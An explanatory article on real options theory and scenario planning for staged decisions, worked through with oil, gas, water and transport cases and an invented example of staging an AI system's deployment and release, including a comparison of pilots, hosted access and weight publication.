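# Real options and scenario analysis for staged deployment decisions

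## Staged decisions, real options and scenarios

A staged deployment commits resources to a project, or releases a technology, in steps, with a choice at each step to continue, wait or stop. Oil companies, for example, explore a field first and pay for wells, processing plant and shipping only if what they find justifies the next outlay. Similarly, a hospital group might try new software on two wards before buying it for forty, and a developer might give an AI system to a few hundred testers before opening it to the public. A small first stage whose results inform the larger commitment is called a pilot.

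Real options theory and scenario analysis both deal with staged decisions. Real options theory came from finance and is used to value the freedom to choose later. A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to take a later action such as expanding, delaying or stopping a project. Taking that action is called exercising the option. Scenario analysis came from military, government and corporate planning and is used to describe the different futures in which the later choices might be made.

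### Why not deciding yet can be worth something

The usual test of a project is its net present value (NPV), which is its expected benefits minus costs, with later amounts discounted to their value today. "Expected" means averaged over the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Discounting allows for the return that money could earn in the meantime. At an interest rate of 10%, 100 today grows to 110 in a year, so an analyst divides an amount due in one year by 1.1 and an amount due in two years by 1.1². Under the conventional rule, a firm goes ahead if the NPV is positive.

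The rule can give the wrong answer even when every input is correct. An article on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, retells an example by the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. A factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever, starting this year. A widget sells for $200 today. Next year the price will move to $300 or $100, with equal probability, and stay there, so the expected price is $200 in every year. At 10% interest, this year's sale and the expected sales in all later years are worth $2,200 today. Subtracting the factory's cost gives an NPV of $600, so under the rule the firm should build.

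Suppose instead that the firm waits a year and builds only if the price has gone up. If it builds, it pays $1,600 next year, or about $1,455 in today's money, for an income worth $3,000. It has a 50% chance of gaining about $1,545 and otherwise gains nothing, so waiting is worth about $773, which is $173 more than building now.

If the price rises, the firm that waited is about $55 worse off than the firm that built at once, because it missed a sale at $200 and paying for the factory later makes up only part of the loss. If the price falls, the firm that built at once loses $400 and the firm that waited loses nothing. The $173 is half of $400 minus half of $55.

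The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, explains that waiting has value only under three conditions. The outcome must be uncertain. The decision must be irreversible, meaning impossible or costly to undo; a firm that could sell its factory back for $1,600 would have little reason to hesitate. And the decision-maker must be able to learn something in the meantime. This last condition is the easiest to forget, but without it delay has a cost and brings no gain.

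The argument entered economics through the environment. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, began from a complaint that studies of pollution damage had treated a matter of probabilities as though it were certain. Claude Henry published a similar analysis in the same year. The typical problem in this literature is a forest that its owner can preserve or clear for farming, and the OECD chapter gives a version with two periods. Clearing now brings known benefits, D0 in the first period and D1 in the second. Preserving brings V0 now and then either a high value, Vhigh, with probability p, or a low one, Vlow. An owner who had to commit for ever to preservation could expect

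V0 + p × Vhigh + (1 − p) × Vlow.

An owner who preserves for now and looks again later does better, provided that D1 lies between the two possible values of the forest. When the forest turns out to be of low value the owner clears it after all, and the expected value becomes

V0 + p × Vhigh + (1 − p) × D1.

The difference is (1 − p) × (D1 − Vlow), the probability of the disappointing outcome multiplied by what the owner saves by being able to respond to it. Clearing at once must now be worth more than the higher figure, a stricter test than beating permanent preservation.

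Environmental economists call the value of learning before an irreversible step quasi-option value. A positive quasi-option value does not by itself mean that one should wait, and Fisher and Hanemann (1985) wrote *Quasi-Option Value* partly to correct that misreading. In their model, a developer who can learn by waiting should still proceed immediately if the first-period gain exceeds the expected loss in the bad outcome. Irreversibility is one more cost to weigh against the benefits. The finance literature usually reports a slightly different quantity, the value of waiting minus the value of acting now, as in the widget example. If this difference is positive, waiting is the better choice. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, examines how the two measures are related. Readers told that a project has "option value" need to know which measure the writer means.

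Fisher and Hanemann also distinguish two kinds of learning. Independent learning happens whether or not anyone builds anything, and in that case the argument for postponement holds. Dependent learning comes only from going ahead, as when an oil company drills exploratory wells to find out whether a structure holds commercial quantities of oil. This favours doing some development early. How much is an empirical question, since the first well may reveal nearly everything or very little. Fisher and Hanemann thought independent learning was more common in environmental decisions, where a research programme can study the plants in a forest without felling it. Technology decisions are more mixed. An organisation can read about other people's results with an AI system for free, but it will learn little about how its own staff use the system until some of them do. A pilot lets it learn this without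 the cost of the whole project.

### From financial options to real ones

A financial option is a contract that gives its holder the right to buy or sell a security, such as a share, at a fixed price called the exercise price. An option to buy is a call, and an option to sell is a put. The holder of a call exercises it if the share is worth more than the exercise price and otherwise lets it lapse. In the early 1970s, Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton worked out how to price these contracts.

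Myers (1976), in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing*, observed that much of what a company owns resembles an option. He split a firm's value into its assets in place and its growth opportunities, which are chances to invest later on terms that may turn out to be good. A growth opportunity works like a call option whose exercise price is the future investment. The published version (1977) calls such assets "real options."

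Myers also noticed that a company, unlike the holder of an option on a share, might not exercise its option even when doing so pays. As an illustration, consider a firm that owes its creditors 20, has no other assets, and can invest 100 to produce an asset worth 110. The investment is worth making, but shareholders who put in 100 would keep only 90 after the creditors were paid, so they let the opportunity go. The same concern applies well beyond debt, since a right to stop a project has the value an analyst computes for it only if the people in charge would actually stop.

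Real options differ from financial options in other ways too. Standard option pricing relies on a traded security, or a portfolio of them, whose price moves with the value of the underlying asset. Cornelius, Van de Putte and Romani (2005), in *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell*, point out that such a security becomes harder and more expensive to find the further a project is from financial markets. They add that a company's own moves can change the value of its option. Buying a share option seldom affects the share, whereas every competitor learns of a decision to explore an oil field. Finally, managers have to design many real options into a project and pay for them, as when a firm builds a plant with room for a second production line.

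In *Real Options*, Trigeorgis illustrates the main types of real option with an oil company that holds a one-year lease on undeveloped land. In the table, V is the present value of the cash flows from the completed project and I is the outlay needed to obtain them. The expression max(V − I, 0) means the larger of V − I and zero, since the company invests only if V exceeds I.

| Option | What the holder may do | Value at the moment of choice |
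|---|---|---|
| Defer | Wait until the lease is about to expire before investing | max(V − I, 0) |
| Stage | Pay in instalments, and stop before any one of them | The value of the remaining stages minus the next instalment, or zero if that is negative |
| Expand | Pay a further sum E to enlarge the project by a fraction x | V + max(xV − E, 0) |
| Contract | Cut the project by a fraction c and save a planned outlay S | max(S − cV, 0), in addition to V |
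| Abandon | Give up the project for its resale value A | max(V, A) |
| Switch | Change to a cheaper input or a more profitable product | The gain from the change, or zero if there is none |

Each stage in a staged project is an option on the stages after it, so the whole plan is a chain of options on options. A first stage that loses money on its own can therefore still be worth paying for. Trigeorgis gives the example of a refinery built on a new process. The refinery is unattractive in isolation, but it would make a series of similar plants possible if the process worked.

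He corrects the usual method by defining a project's expanded NPV as its static NPV plus the value of the options that come with active management. Static NPV is the project's value if managers choose a course at the start and stick to it whatever happens. However, several options on the same project interact, so their combined value may differ from the sum of their separate values. For example, the right to abandon a plant is worth less to a firm that can already cut its output to almost nothing.

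Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty* gave real options theory the form most economists now learn. A firm that invests irreversibly exercises its option to invest and gives up the chance to wait for new information. The value of that chance is a cost of the project, so the project's value should exceed its direct costs by a margin before the firm commits.

### Scenarios and forecasts

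All of these calculations depend on some account of what might happen. For an option on a share, the analyst can measure how much the price has moved in the past. A decision about a new technology has no comparable record, and the developments that matter most may never have happened before.

A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could unfold. It differs from a forecast, which states what someone expects to happen. In *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026) write that planners normally prepare a small set of contrasting scenarios and describe how each would affect the organisation. They trace the method to the French government, the RAND Corporation (an American research institute) and the US military in the 1950s. The oil company Shell brought it into business.

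Shell produced its first six full scenarios in 1972, covering economic growth, oil supply and oil prices. They raised the possibility that, after decades of steady expansion, supply could be interrupted and prices could then jump. The Arab oil embargo soon brought both. Pierre Wack, who helped found the practice at Shell, later argued that forecasts fail when people need them most. Forecasters generally assume that the future will resemble the present, so their forecasts work well in stable periods but poorly at the turning points that make whole strategies obsolete.

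Cornelius and colleagues also credit Shell's scenarios with anticipating several later shifts, including the fall in oil prices in the mid-1980s, but concede that the planners underestimated the rise of China and the new scale of global terrorism. This record is weaker evidence than it looks, because two of the three authors worked for Shell and they list successes and failures without comparing the scenarios with forecasts others made in the same years. The authors regard predictive accuracy as secondary, and think a scenario succeeds if managers come to understand the forces behind events and how they interact.

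Cornelius and colleagues therefore regard oil at $20 a barrel and oil at $40 a barrel as merely two forecasts under different assumptions. A scenario would also include the chain of events that leads to each price and the points along the way at which things could go differently.

Scenarios do not select projects, however, so Cornelius and colleagues propose combining them with real options. They claim that scenarios can contribute in three ways. First, scenarios can help managers identify options they would otherwise overlook. Second, they can help managers decide when to exercise an option, because a causal story suggests what to watch. A planner can draw a signpost from the story, which is an indicator that helps show which scenario is unfolding, and can set a trigger, which is the level of value or of an indicator at which to act. Third, scenarios can supply inputs for valuing an option,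 where they play part of the role that past volatility plays for options on shares.

The proposal is plausible, but the article supports it with only one worked case, a hindsight account of what the combined method "could have" done at a West African gas field. Still, the need for such a combination seems widely felt. Chermack and colleagues introduce a recent article by Smit and Moraitis that starts from the same gap: scenario planners often lack the numerical detail to guide a bid or its timing, while real options models are usually too technical for executives to use directly.

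### An illustrative deployment

Suppose an organisation can deploy an AI system throughout its operations at an unrecoverable cost of 100 million, in any currency. The deployment's value depends on how quickly the capability of such systems improves. The organisation's planners have written three scenarios and assigned each a probability, called its scenario weight. All the figures are invented.

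| Scenario | Weight | Value of full deployment | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | 0.35 | 220 | 120 |
| Steady progress | 0.30 | 110 | 10 |
| Stalled progress | 0.35 | 30 | −70 |

The organisation could also run a pilot first. The pilot costs 10 and delays the full decision by a year, which multiplies all later gains and costs by 0.9 (a discount rate of about 11%).

The commit-now value is the net present value of committing fully today:

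(0.35 × 220) + (0.30 × 110) + (0.35 × 30) − 100 = 120.5 − 100 = 20.5.

Under the conventional rule, the organisation should deploy. But 20.5 is an average, and none of the scenarios yields anything close to it. The organisation gains 120 in one scenario, roughly breaks even in another, and loses 70 in the last, which has a weight of more than a third. The calculation also assumes that the organisation spends the full 100 in every scenario, including the one in which a year's experience might have persuaded it not to. Comparing 20.5 with the staged value, the net present value of a plan to buy information first and then commit or stop, shows whether the freedom to stop is worth having. The answer depends on how well the pilot's results distinguish the scenarios, the price of the pilot and the cost of the delay.

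The figure of 20.5 also depends on the weights. Someone who expects progress to stall will reject 0.35 for the fast scenario, and the planners may have no record to support it. Economists call uncertainty about the probabilities themselves ambiguity, and averaging conceals it. The calculation leaves out other people as well. A rival might deploy during the pilot year, which would give the organisation a motive for preemption, or acting early so that the rival doesn't act first. If the system fails in use, part of the damage may fall on customers or bystanders whose losses are not counted in the 100.

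## Using scenarios to find the options

The example gave the organisation two options, full deployment and a pilot. Real organisations have to find their options before they can value them, and many options exist only if somebody takes a small step early. Scenarios help people find options by replacing a general worry about the future with specific circumstances they can prepare for.

### From uncertainties to scenarios

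Planners should define the problem before they have a project in mind. New Zealand's Ministry of Transport, in *Adaptive Investment Management* (2016), advises them to describe a need without assuming how to meet it. If the complaint is congestion, they should write down travel times and congestion costs rather than "more road capacity", which would rule out every solution except roads.

They then list the uncertainties that affect the need and choose the critical ones, which are those that could change the result a great deal and that the organisation can hope to learn more about in time to act. The choice depends on who takes part. Bräutigam, Esche and Mehler-Bicher, in *Uncertainty as a key value driver of real options*, recommend a team of four to six people from different functions, since engineers tend to overlook legal risks and a lawyer may misjudge how a new product will perform.

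*Embedding Real Options in Scenario Planning* (Favato and Vecchiato, 2016) describes two ways of turning uncertainties into scenarios. In the inductive method, experts and managers talk until they broadly agree on a set of stories. In the deductive method, planners rank the uncertainties, take the two most critical, and give each two contrasting outcomes. Combining these outcomes produces a 2 × 2 matrix with one scenario in each cell.

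Suppose the organisation in the example built its own AI system and is considering offering it to outsiders. Its planners build their scenarios around the pace of progress and the strength of the safeguards against misuse. For pace, they keep the fast and stalled outcomes from the earlier example and drop the steady one.

| | Safeguards hold | Safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast progress** | Demand outgrows capacity, and better versions soon replace the system | Each version is more capable, and users find ways to misuse it |
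| **Stalled progress** | The system stays useful for years while rivals catch up | The system barely improves, and repeated incidents drive customers away |

The matrix is quick to draw and easy to remember, but only two things vary in it. It includes energy prices, new laws and the actions of rivals only if somebody writes them into one of the stories. The two uncertainties must also be able to vary independently. If fast progress made the safeguards almost certain to fail, the top left cell would describe a very unlikely future. *Whether and When to Invest in Transportation Projects* (2021) warns that inconsistent scenarios can give managers a false picture of the future and make an organisation slower to change. It also warns that a dominant personality can narrow the range of scenarios a group considers.

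### Treating each scenario as certain

Planners next take each scenario in turn, suppose they know it will happen, and ask what they would want to have ready when it does. Cornelius and colleagues borrow this step from the management scholar Paul Schoemaker, who illustrated it with an imagined telephone call from God. If Noah knows that it will rain for forty days, he can start thinking about a boat, but he may never get that far if he regards a flood as a remote possibility.

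This also makes it easier for people who disagree about the future to work together. Deloitte consultants reported in Mondaq's *Strategic Flexibility in Media and Entertainment* (2006) that most disputes about strategy are really about which conditions will arise, and that informed people tend to agree on the response once the conditions are fixed. The consultants rely on their own experience and give no data, but the claim is plausible. Two colleagues who disagree about the pace of AI progress can both work out what their organisation would need if progress were fast.

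The planners then work backwards from each wish to the smallest action needed today to keep it possible. The Ministry of Transport gives the example of a road to a port whose trade may or may not grow as ships get larger. If growth were certain, the planners would want a better road. That road would need a route, a design and official approval, so they can prepare these now and decide whether to build once they know more about demand. In the meantime, they can make small improvements at the worst bottlenecks.

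Keeping the route open prevents anyone from making full use of the land. In Wellington, houses fell into disrepair along a strip reserved for a motorway extension. The ministry suggests allowing cheap, short-lived buildings such as sheds, with a condition in the title that the authority may take the land back after a set number of years. Allowing ordinary houses would bring in more money from the land but make it much harder for the authority to take it back.

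Creating, holding and exercising an option each have a cost. The option also has a last possible date, which may come from a licence, a contract or the time needed to build something. A company can run out of money before then, and Bräutigam and colleagues point out that its cash divided by its spending rate may set the expiry date for all its options.

They also offer a way to check the list, which is to match each uncertainty with a type of option. For example, staging helps when a firm is unsure of a product's quality, because it can stop after a disappointing test. Waiting or switching helps when the firm is unsure which technical standard will win. If a critical uncertainty has no matching option, the planners have either missed an option or found a risk they cannot manage.

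### From wishes to a table

Treating a scenario as certain makes almost every preparation look worthwhile, so the planners now have to account for the costs. The table below does this for the AI system, with invented figures in millions. A system's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them and suitable computers can run the system.

| Option | Fast, safeguards hold | Fast, safeguards fail | Stalled, safeguards hold | Stalled, safeguards fail | Create | Hold for a year | Exercise | Last possible date |
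|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarge the service with reserved computers | Yes | No | No | No | 2 | 3 | 40 | Month 12, when the reservation ends |
| Replace the system with a better version | Yes | Yes | No | No | 2 | 0 | 15 | Month 12, when the contract renews |
| Suspend outside access | No | Yes | No | Yes | 3 | 1 | 5 | Publication of the weights |
| Return to the old way of working | No | Yes | No | Yes | 0 | 4 | 6 | Month 18, when the old software licence ends |
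| Publish the weights | No | No | Yes | No | 0 | 1 | 1 | None, while the weights stay secret |

"Yes" means the organisation would want to exercise the option in that scenario. Records of use and incidents would help in all four scenarios, so the organisation should keep them. The Deloitte consultants call such actions core elements of a strategy. They call the rest contingent elements and suggest holding them as options.

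Creating all five options costs 7, and holding them for a year costs another 9. The total of 16 is large compared with the commit-now value of 20.5 in the earlier example. The Mondaq article includes an alternative, a single strategy that is good enough in every scenario but ideal in none. This makes sense when the options would cost more than the organisation loses by using a less than ideal strategy.

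Choosing among the options requires some arithmetic, which the scenarios do not supply. Favato and Vecchiato, citing a 2003 article by Miller and Waller, say that the literature gives little guidance on closing this gap. According to the Ministry of Transport, planners usually don't need to value an option. They only need to show that a plan with the option beats a plan without it. Upper and lower limits on the probabilities are often enough to show this.

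Suppose that suspending outside access would cost 5 and prevent damage of 60 if the safeguards failed, a net saving of 55. If the option to suspend access costs 4 in its first year, it is worth having when the probability of failure that year exceeds 4/55, or about 7%. Keeping the old way of working available also costs 4. If restoring it costs 6 but rebuilding it from nothing would cost 30, the option saves 24 when the organisation needs it, and the threshold is 4/24, or about 17%. Planners who put the probability of failure anywhere from 20% to 60% should therefore pay for both options.

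### Which releases can be undone

The same method applies to the form of release. A developer can widen access in steps, and at each step it should know how it would withdraw that access.

| Step | Users | Means of withdrawal | What withdrawal cannot undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's staff | Close accounts and stop the system | Work already done, and any effects on outside systems |
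| Restricted access | A few vetted organisations | End agreements and cancel access keys | What the partners learned, and the outputs they kept |
| Limited release | A capped number of customers | Suspend customers or remove features | Outputs already in circulation |
| General release through hosted access | Anyone who signs up | Change or close the service | Outputs in circulation on a much larger scale |
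| Publication of the weights | Anyone with suitable computers | Stop distributing the developer's own copy | Continued use of every other copy, including altered ones |

Under hosted access, users send requests to a system that stays on computers the developer controls. The developer can therefore limit, alter or stop future use, though it cannot recall a harmful output that somebody has already saved. Once it publishes the weights, it loses this control. A licence may forbid certain uses but cannot physically prevent them. Users can alter the weights to remove safeguards, and they can keep using the old version after a corrected one is released.

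Hosted access is reversible only if the weights stay secure and the developer remains willing to shut the service down. If a thief copies the weights, the developer loses control just as it would by publishing them. A developer can easily suspend twenty testers, but closing a service that hospitals use every day may do more harm than the fault that prompted the closure. The developer is then less likely to close it, even though doing so is no harder technically. It therefore has to arrange how it would withdraw a release before making it. Customers need to accept the suspension clause when they sign up, and the hospitals need a working alternative before they come to rely on the system.

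Publishing weights lets outside researchers examine the system directly and lets customers run it on their own premises without depending on the developer to stay in business. A developer that starts with hosted access delays these benefits but can still publish later, whereas one that publishes first can never return to hosted access alone. The table gives publication an exercise cost of 1, which is far too low if the developer values its option to suspend access, because publishing destroys that option.

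During a period of hosted access, the developer learns how people use the system as supplied, but very little about what they would do after altering it. The developer would have to learn that separately, for example by asking testers to remove the safeguards from a copy it controls.

### The West African gas field

The main worked example of the combined method comes from Cornelius and colleagues. They imagine a company that found a large amount of natural gas in West Africa in the mid-1990s. To sell it in Europe or North America, the company would have to pipe it there or ship it as liquefied natural gas (LNG). LNG requires expensive plants and ships to cool the gas into a liquid, store it, transport it and turn it back into gas at its destination.

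US gas averaged $2.0 per million British thermal units (MMBtu) between 1991 and 1999. At that price the chain had a negative NPV for the American market, and few people expected the market to change. But between January 2000 and January 2005 the price averaged $4.6. Its annual volatility rose from about 57% to more than 100%. Stricter environmental rules and efficient gas-fired power stations had raised demand, while restrictions on drilling had held back supply.

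Cornelius and colleagues argue that planners who traced these causes could have anticipated the break. Scenarios would then have indicated that the option to develop the field might be maturing, meaning that exercising it might soon be profitable. In their account, the combined analysis could have led the company to invest in the whole LNG chain, with an option to expand later.

The example doesn't establish this. Its authors already knew what had happened to the price when they chose which causes to trace. They give no cost for the LNG chain and compute no option value, so a reader cannot tell whether $4.6 would have been enough. They also compare a conventional analysis at the old price with a combined analysis that anticipates a higher one, but a conventional analyst who expected $4.6 might have approved the project too.

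The rise in volatility doesn't support their conclusion either. Greater volatility makes an option more valuable to hold, but also strengthens the case for waiting, since the company has more to lose by committing just before the price falls. Building the entire chain means exercising the option to develop the field. Working backwards would have led to smaller preparations, such as drafting a preliminary design, extending the company's rights to the field, or signing a provisional agreement with a shipping firm.

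We can illustrate the missing calculation with an invented delivery cost of $3.50 per MMBtu. At that cost, the company loses $1.50 per MMBtu at the old price and gains $1.10 at the new one. If the two prices are equally likely, committing now loses $0.20 per MMBtu on average. The right to wait and build only if the price rises is worth half of $1.10, or $0.55, before discounting and the cost of keeping the right. This assumes that the price, once high, stays high for the life of the plant.

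Cornelius and colleagues expected the United States to need much larger LNG imports. But drilling companies then learned to extract gas cheaply from shale, a fine-grained rock, and by 2017 the country was exporting more natural gas than it imported. An LNG chain that was ready by 2000 would have had several good years before this shift. A company that waited for the evidence of 2000 to 2005 and then built for the American market would have needed other buyers for much of its gas.

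### Scenarios that nobody wrote

The planners knew about shale. Cornelius and colleagues mention it among the sources likely to provide most of the growth in US production, but they treat its high cost as settled and use that cost as a reason to expect imports. A causal diagram they presented at a conference in 2004 has the same gap. Its nine boxes include the depletion of cheap American reserves, growing demand, and a higher and more volatile price, but not a rise in supply, although high prices give companies a strong reason to look for cheaper ways to drill.

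One useful check is to reverse each factor that the scenarios hold fixed. Had the gas planners asked what would happen if shale became cheap, they would have had a scenario in which America needed no imports. Treating that scenario as certain would have led them to want the right to send cargoes to Europe instead. The AI matrix needs the same check. If a rival published the weights of an equally capable system, for example, suspending access would do little to prevent misuse.

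Even so, managers may reject a scenario they are given. Chermack and colleagues summarise a study by González and Heracleous of NASA's Johnson Space Center, whose new director asked in 2005 for a twenty-year strategy. A team from outside the leadership prepared three futures. In one, the centre would link NASA with commercial and international partners. Many leaders thought commercial human spaceflight unrealistic, and at a retreat in 2006 they replaced the team's scenarios with their own, which kept to the centre's traditional assumptions. The team's work could not prepare the centre in 2006 for a future its leaders had ruled out, although the idea of linking partners later influenced the centre's alliances and organisation.

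Staging offers some protection against futures missing from the list of scenarios. Bräutigam and colleagues write that unknown uncertainties are a major cause of project failure and that staging helps because managers can still change the project's scale. They doubt that anyone can value this benefit, because the valuation would need inputs for events that nobody has imagined.

The Ministry of Transport illustrates the protection with a city in a drought that is considering a $1 billion desalination plant to turn seawater into drinking water. The city wastes the money if it commits at once and the rain returns, but it runs short of water if it does nothing and the drought continues. Under the staged plan, it spends $50 million on a study, $50 million on approvals and $100 million on a site before it commits $800 million to construction. It can stop after any of the first three steps and avoid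 spending the remaining $800 million to $950 million.

The ministry's diagram includes only drought and rain, but the city could also stop because people had moved away or somebody had found a cheaper source of water. The city would have to do most of the preparatory work for any plant, so the staged plan adds little to the cost unless the reviews cause delay. Delay can matter in a drought, and the ministry warns that it may be wise to start building when construction time is uncertain. Once construction begins, the city has committed four-fifths of the money and lost most of the protection the staged plan offers, so its planners should ask again beforehand what their scenarios leave out.

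## Valuing a staged plan when scenarios have probabilities

Committing to the AI system now is worth 20.5 to the organisation, but it could first run a pilot that costs 10 and takes a year. To value this staged plan, its analysts work backward from the last decision to the first, a procedure called backward induction. This order is necessary because the pilot is worth something only if its results could change what the organisation does next.

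### Working back from the last decision

Suppose the pilot shows for certain which scenario is unfolding. Real pilots can give misleading results, which lowers their value. In a year, the organisation will face one of three simple choices.

| Pilot result | Probability | Gain from committing | Gain from stopping | Better choice | Value of that choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | 0.35 | 120 | 0 | Commit | 120 |
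| Steady progress | 0.30 | 10 | 0 | Commit | 10 |
| Stalled progress | 0.35 | −70 | 0 | Stop | 0 |

The analysts weight the last column by the probabilities, multiply by 0.9 for the year's delay, and subtract the cost of the pilot:

0.9 × [(0.35 × 120) + (0.30 × 10) + (0.35 × 0)] − 10 = 30.5.

The staged value exceeds the commit-now value by 10. Under steady progress, the staged plan loses money overall because a gain of 10 received a year late is worth slightly less than the pilot cost. The organisation should still commit in that case, because it has already spent the money for the pilot.

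The difference of 10 has three parts. The organisation avoids a loss of 70 in a scenario with a weight of 0.35, which is worth 0.9 × 0.35 × 70 = 22.05. Delay costs a tenth of the commit-now value, or 2.05, and the pilot costs 10. The organisation could pay up to 20 for the pilot before committing now became the better plan. At a price of 10, it could wait about three years and eight months for the results, if the payoffs didn't change.

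Oil companies face a similar choice. Fedorov, Hagspiel and Lerdahl, in *Real options approach for a staged field development with optional wells*, compare drilling all the wells in a small field at the start with drilling a few and adding others later. They too assume that the first stage reveals everything about the reservoir. Staging lets the company avoid drilling uneconomic wells, but it delays income and may let some oil migrate out of reach. They also count a benefit that the AI example leaves out, because engineers can place the later wells better using what they learn from the first ones. In the AI example, if lessons from the pilot raised the value of full deployment by 5%, the staged value would rise from 30.5 to about 35.5.

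### When wider uncertainty helps

Now spread the three values of full deployment from 220, 110 and 30 to 250, 110 and 0. The average is still 120.5, so the commit-now value is still 20.5. The staged value, however, rises to

0.9 × [(0.35 × 150) + (0.30 × 10)] − 10 = 39.95.

The organisation gains another 30 if progress is fast, but loses nothing more if progress stalls, because it would have stopped anyway. This is why option theorists say that uncertainty makes an option more valuable.

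The statement does not always hold. Suppose the values were 145, 110 and 105, which also average 120.5. The organisation would commit whatever the pilot showed, so the pilot would only add cost and delay, and the staged value would be 8.45. Spreading the values to 150, 110 and 100 would leave the staged value at 8.45, because the organisation would still never gain by stopping.

Extra uncertainty also adds no value if it resolves too late to affect the decision. Suppose the 110 in the steady scenario is really an average of 180 and 40, with equal probability, and the organisation will learn which only after full deployment. It still has to base its decision on the average, so the staged value stays at 30.5.

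Finally, a wider range may just mean worse prospects. If the stalled value drops from 30 to 0 and nothing else changes, the commit-now value falls to 10 and the staged value stays at 30.5. The advantage of staging grows, but the organisation is no better off.

### The hindsight error

A common mistake is to take the best action in each scenario and average the results. In the example this gives

(0.35 × 120) + (0.30 × 10) + (0.35 × 0) = 45.

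To get 45, the organisation would have to know the scenario already, so that it could commit today if progress were going to be fast or steady and refuse today if progress were going to stall. No plan open to it is therefore worth that much. The most it should pay for a perfect forecast delivered immediately is 45 − 20.5 = 24.5.

A decision may depend only on what the decision-maker knows when making it. Let X be the gain from committing and E the average over the scenarios. Without a pilot, the value today is max(E[X], 0), because the organisation has to choose before it learns X. With a perfect pilot, it is E[max(X, 0)], because the organisation learns X first. Using the second expression when there is no pilot wrongly assumes that the organisation knows X when it chooses.

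The error is easy to see with three scenarios and harder to see in a simulation. Smith (2005), in *Alternative Approaches for Solving Real-Options Problems*, discusses a firm that owns 75% of an oil field. At the end of year 5, it can keep its share, buy its partner's 25% for $40 million, or sell its own share for $100 million. Let Y be the value, in millions, that the firm then expects from its present share. Its best choice is worth

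max(Y, 4Y/3 − 40, 100).

The firm should therefore sell if Y is below 100, buy if it is above 120, and otherwise keep its share.

An analyst can simulate 10,000 possible histories of oil prices and operating costs, but each history includes years 6 to 10. Choosing the best action separately in each history would let the firm use prices from year 8 to make a decision in year 5. Smith avoids this with a method developed by Francis Longstaff and Eduardo Schwartz. The analyst runs a regression across all the histories to estimate how later income depends on the oil price p and operating cost c in year 5. Smith obtains

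Y = −18.49 + 9.77p − 10.06c.

With oil at $25 and operating costs at $11.30, the estimate is about 112, so the firm keeps its share. Like a real firm, it keeps it even in histories where the price later collapses. The field is worth $421 million under this policy, compared with $392 million without the choice.

Smith also found a less obvious version of the error in the original analysis of this field, by Brandão, Dyer and Hahn. To estimate the field's volatility, a measure of how much its value typically moves in a year, they compared today's value with next year's in each simulated history. But they calculated next year's value from the cash flows that the history went on to produce, so the change over a single year included all the later news about the field. Their estimate was 46.6%, whereas 25.5% matched the actual spread of outcomes. The correction cut the value of the firm's options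 from about $41 million to about $20 million. In *Response to Comments* (2005), Brandão, Dyer and Hahn accepted that the concern was valid and proposed a change to their method.

### Which probabilities to use

The example takes its weights from the planners, but option pricing began with a method that doesn't require forecasting probabilities. Suppose a share costs 100 today and will be worth either 130 or 80 in a year. A project will pay 30 if the share rises and nothing if it falls. At an interest rate of 5%, a firm can obtain the same payments by buying 0.6 of a share for 60 and borrowing 45.71 of the price, which means it will owe 48 in a year. If the share rises, the firm's holding will be worth 78, leaving it 30 after it repays the loan. If the share falls, the holding will be worth 48, which is just enough to repay the loan.

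This combination is a replicating portfolio. It costs the firm 14.29 of its own money, so the project must also be worth 14.29. Otherwise a trader could buy the cheaper of the two, sell the more expensive one and make a riskless profit. The calculation doesn't use the actual probability that the share will rise. An analyst can get the same answer with the risk-neutral probability, which is the probability of a rise that would make the share's expected return equal the interest rate. Here it is 0.5, and discounting at 5% gives 0.5 × 30 / 1.05 = 14.29.

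Decision analysts ask the decision-maker for probabilities and roll back a tree of choices and events. Smith and McCardle (1998), in *Valuing Oil Properties*, point out that these analysts rarely consider that a company can reduce its risks by trading securities. They also explain that option pricing cannot cover every risk, because no security pays according to how fast oil flows from a particular reservoir.

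Smith and Nau (1995), in *Valuing Risky Projects*, combined the two. They separate market risks, which a firm can offset by trading, from private risks, which it cannot. An oil price is a market risk because companies can trade oil futures, and a reservoir's flow rate is a private risk. Smith and McCardle describe the calculation for each period, starting with the last:

1. For each possible market outcome, average over the private risks, using the decision-maker's own probabilities and allowing for any aversion to risk.
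2. Average over the market outcomes, using risk-neutral probabilities.
3. Discount at the risk-free interest rate and add the period's cash flow.

Progress in AI capability is largely a private risk. A replicating portfolio for the deployment would have to pay 220, 110 or 30 in the corresponding scenarios, and ordinary shares don't do that. Shares in chip makers and AI developers respond to technical progress, but also to interest rates, competition and export rules. Rapid progress by rivals can even hurt a developer. Borison (2003), in *Real Options Analysis*, raises a similar objection to valuing one textile mill from the shares of others, since the mill may do badly because its competitors do well. He also quotes Dixit and Pindyck's warning that a research venture may have no traded equivalent. A contract that paid according to a benchmark score would track capability more closely, but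 the deployment's value also depends on how the organisation's own staff use the system, which no benchmark measures.

Private risks can still be related to market risks. Suppose an index of technology shares is equally likely to rise or fall under its risk-neutral probabilities, while the planners think a rise has a probability of 0.6. They also believe the scenarios depend on the index:

| Index | Fast | Steady | Stalled |
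|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Falls | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Their own forecast of the index gives overall weights of 0.38, 0.30 and 0.32. Using the risk-neutral probabilities changes the weights to 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35, which lowers the commit-now value from 26.2 to 20.5. The adjustment accounts for the deployment's tendency to do badly when the owners' other investments do badly.

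### Which discount rate to use

Smith (1999), in *Much Ado About Options*, values risks that have no relevant market by averaging the outcomes and discounting at the risk-free rate. The example's discount factor of 0.9 corresponds to a rate of about 11%. At a risk-free rate of 4%, the staged value would be 45/1.04 − 10, or about 33.3. The pilot looks slightly better at the lower rate because delay reduces its value less.

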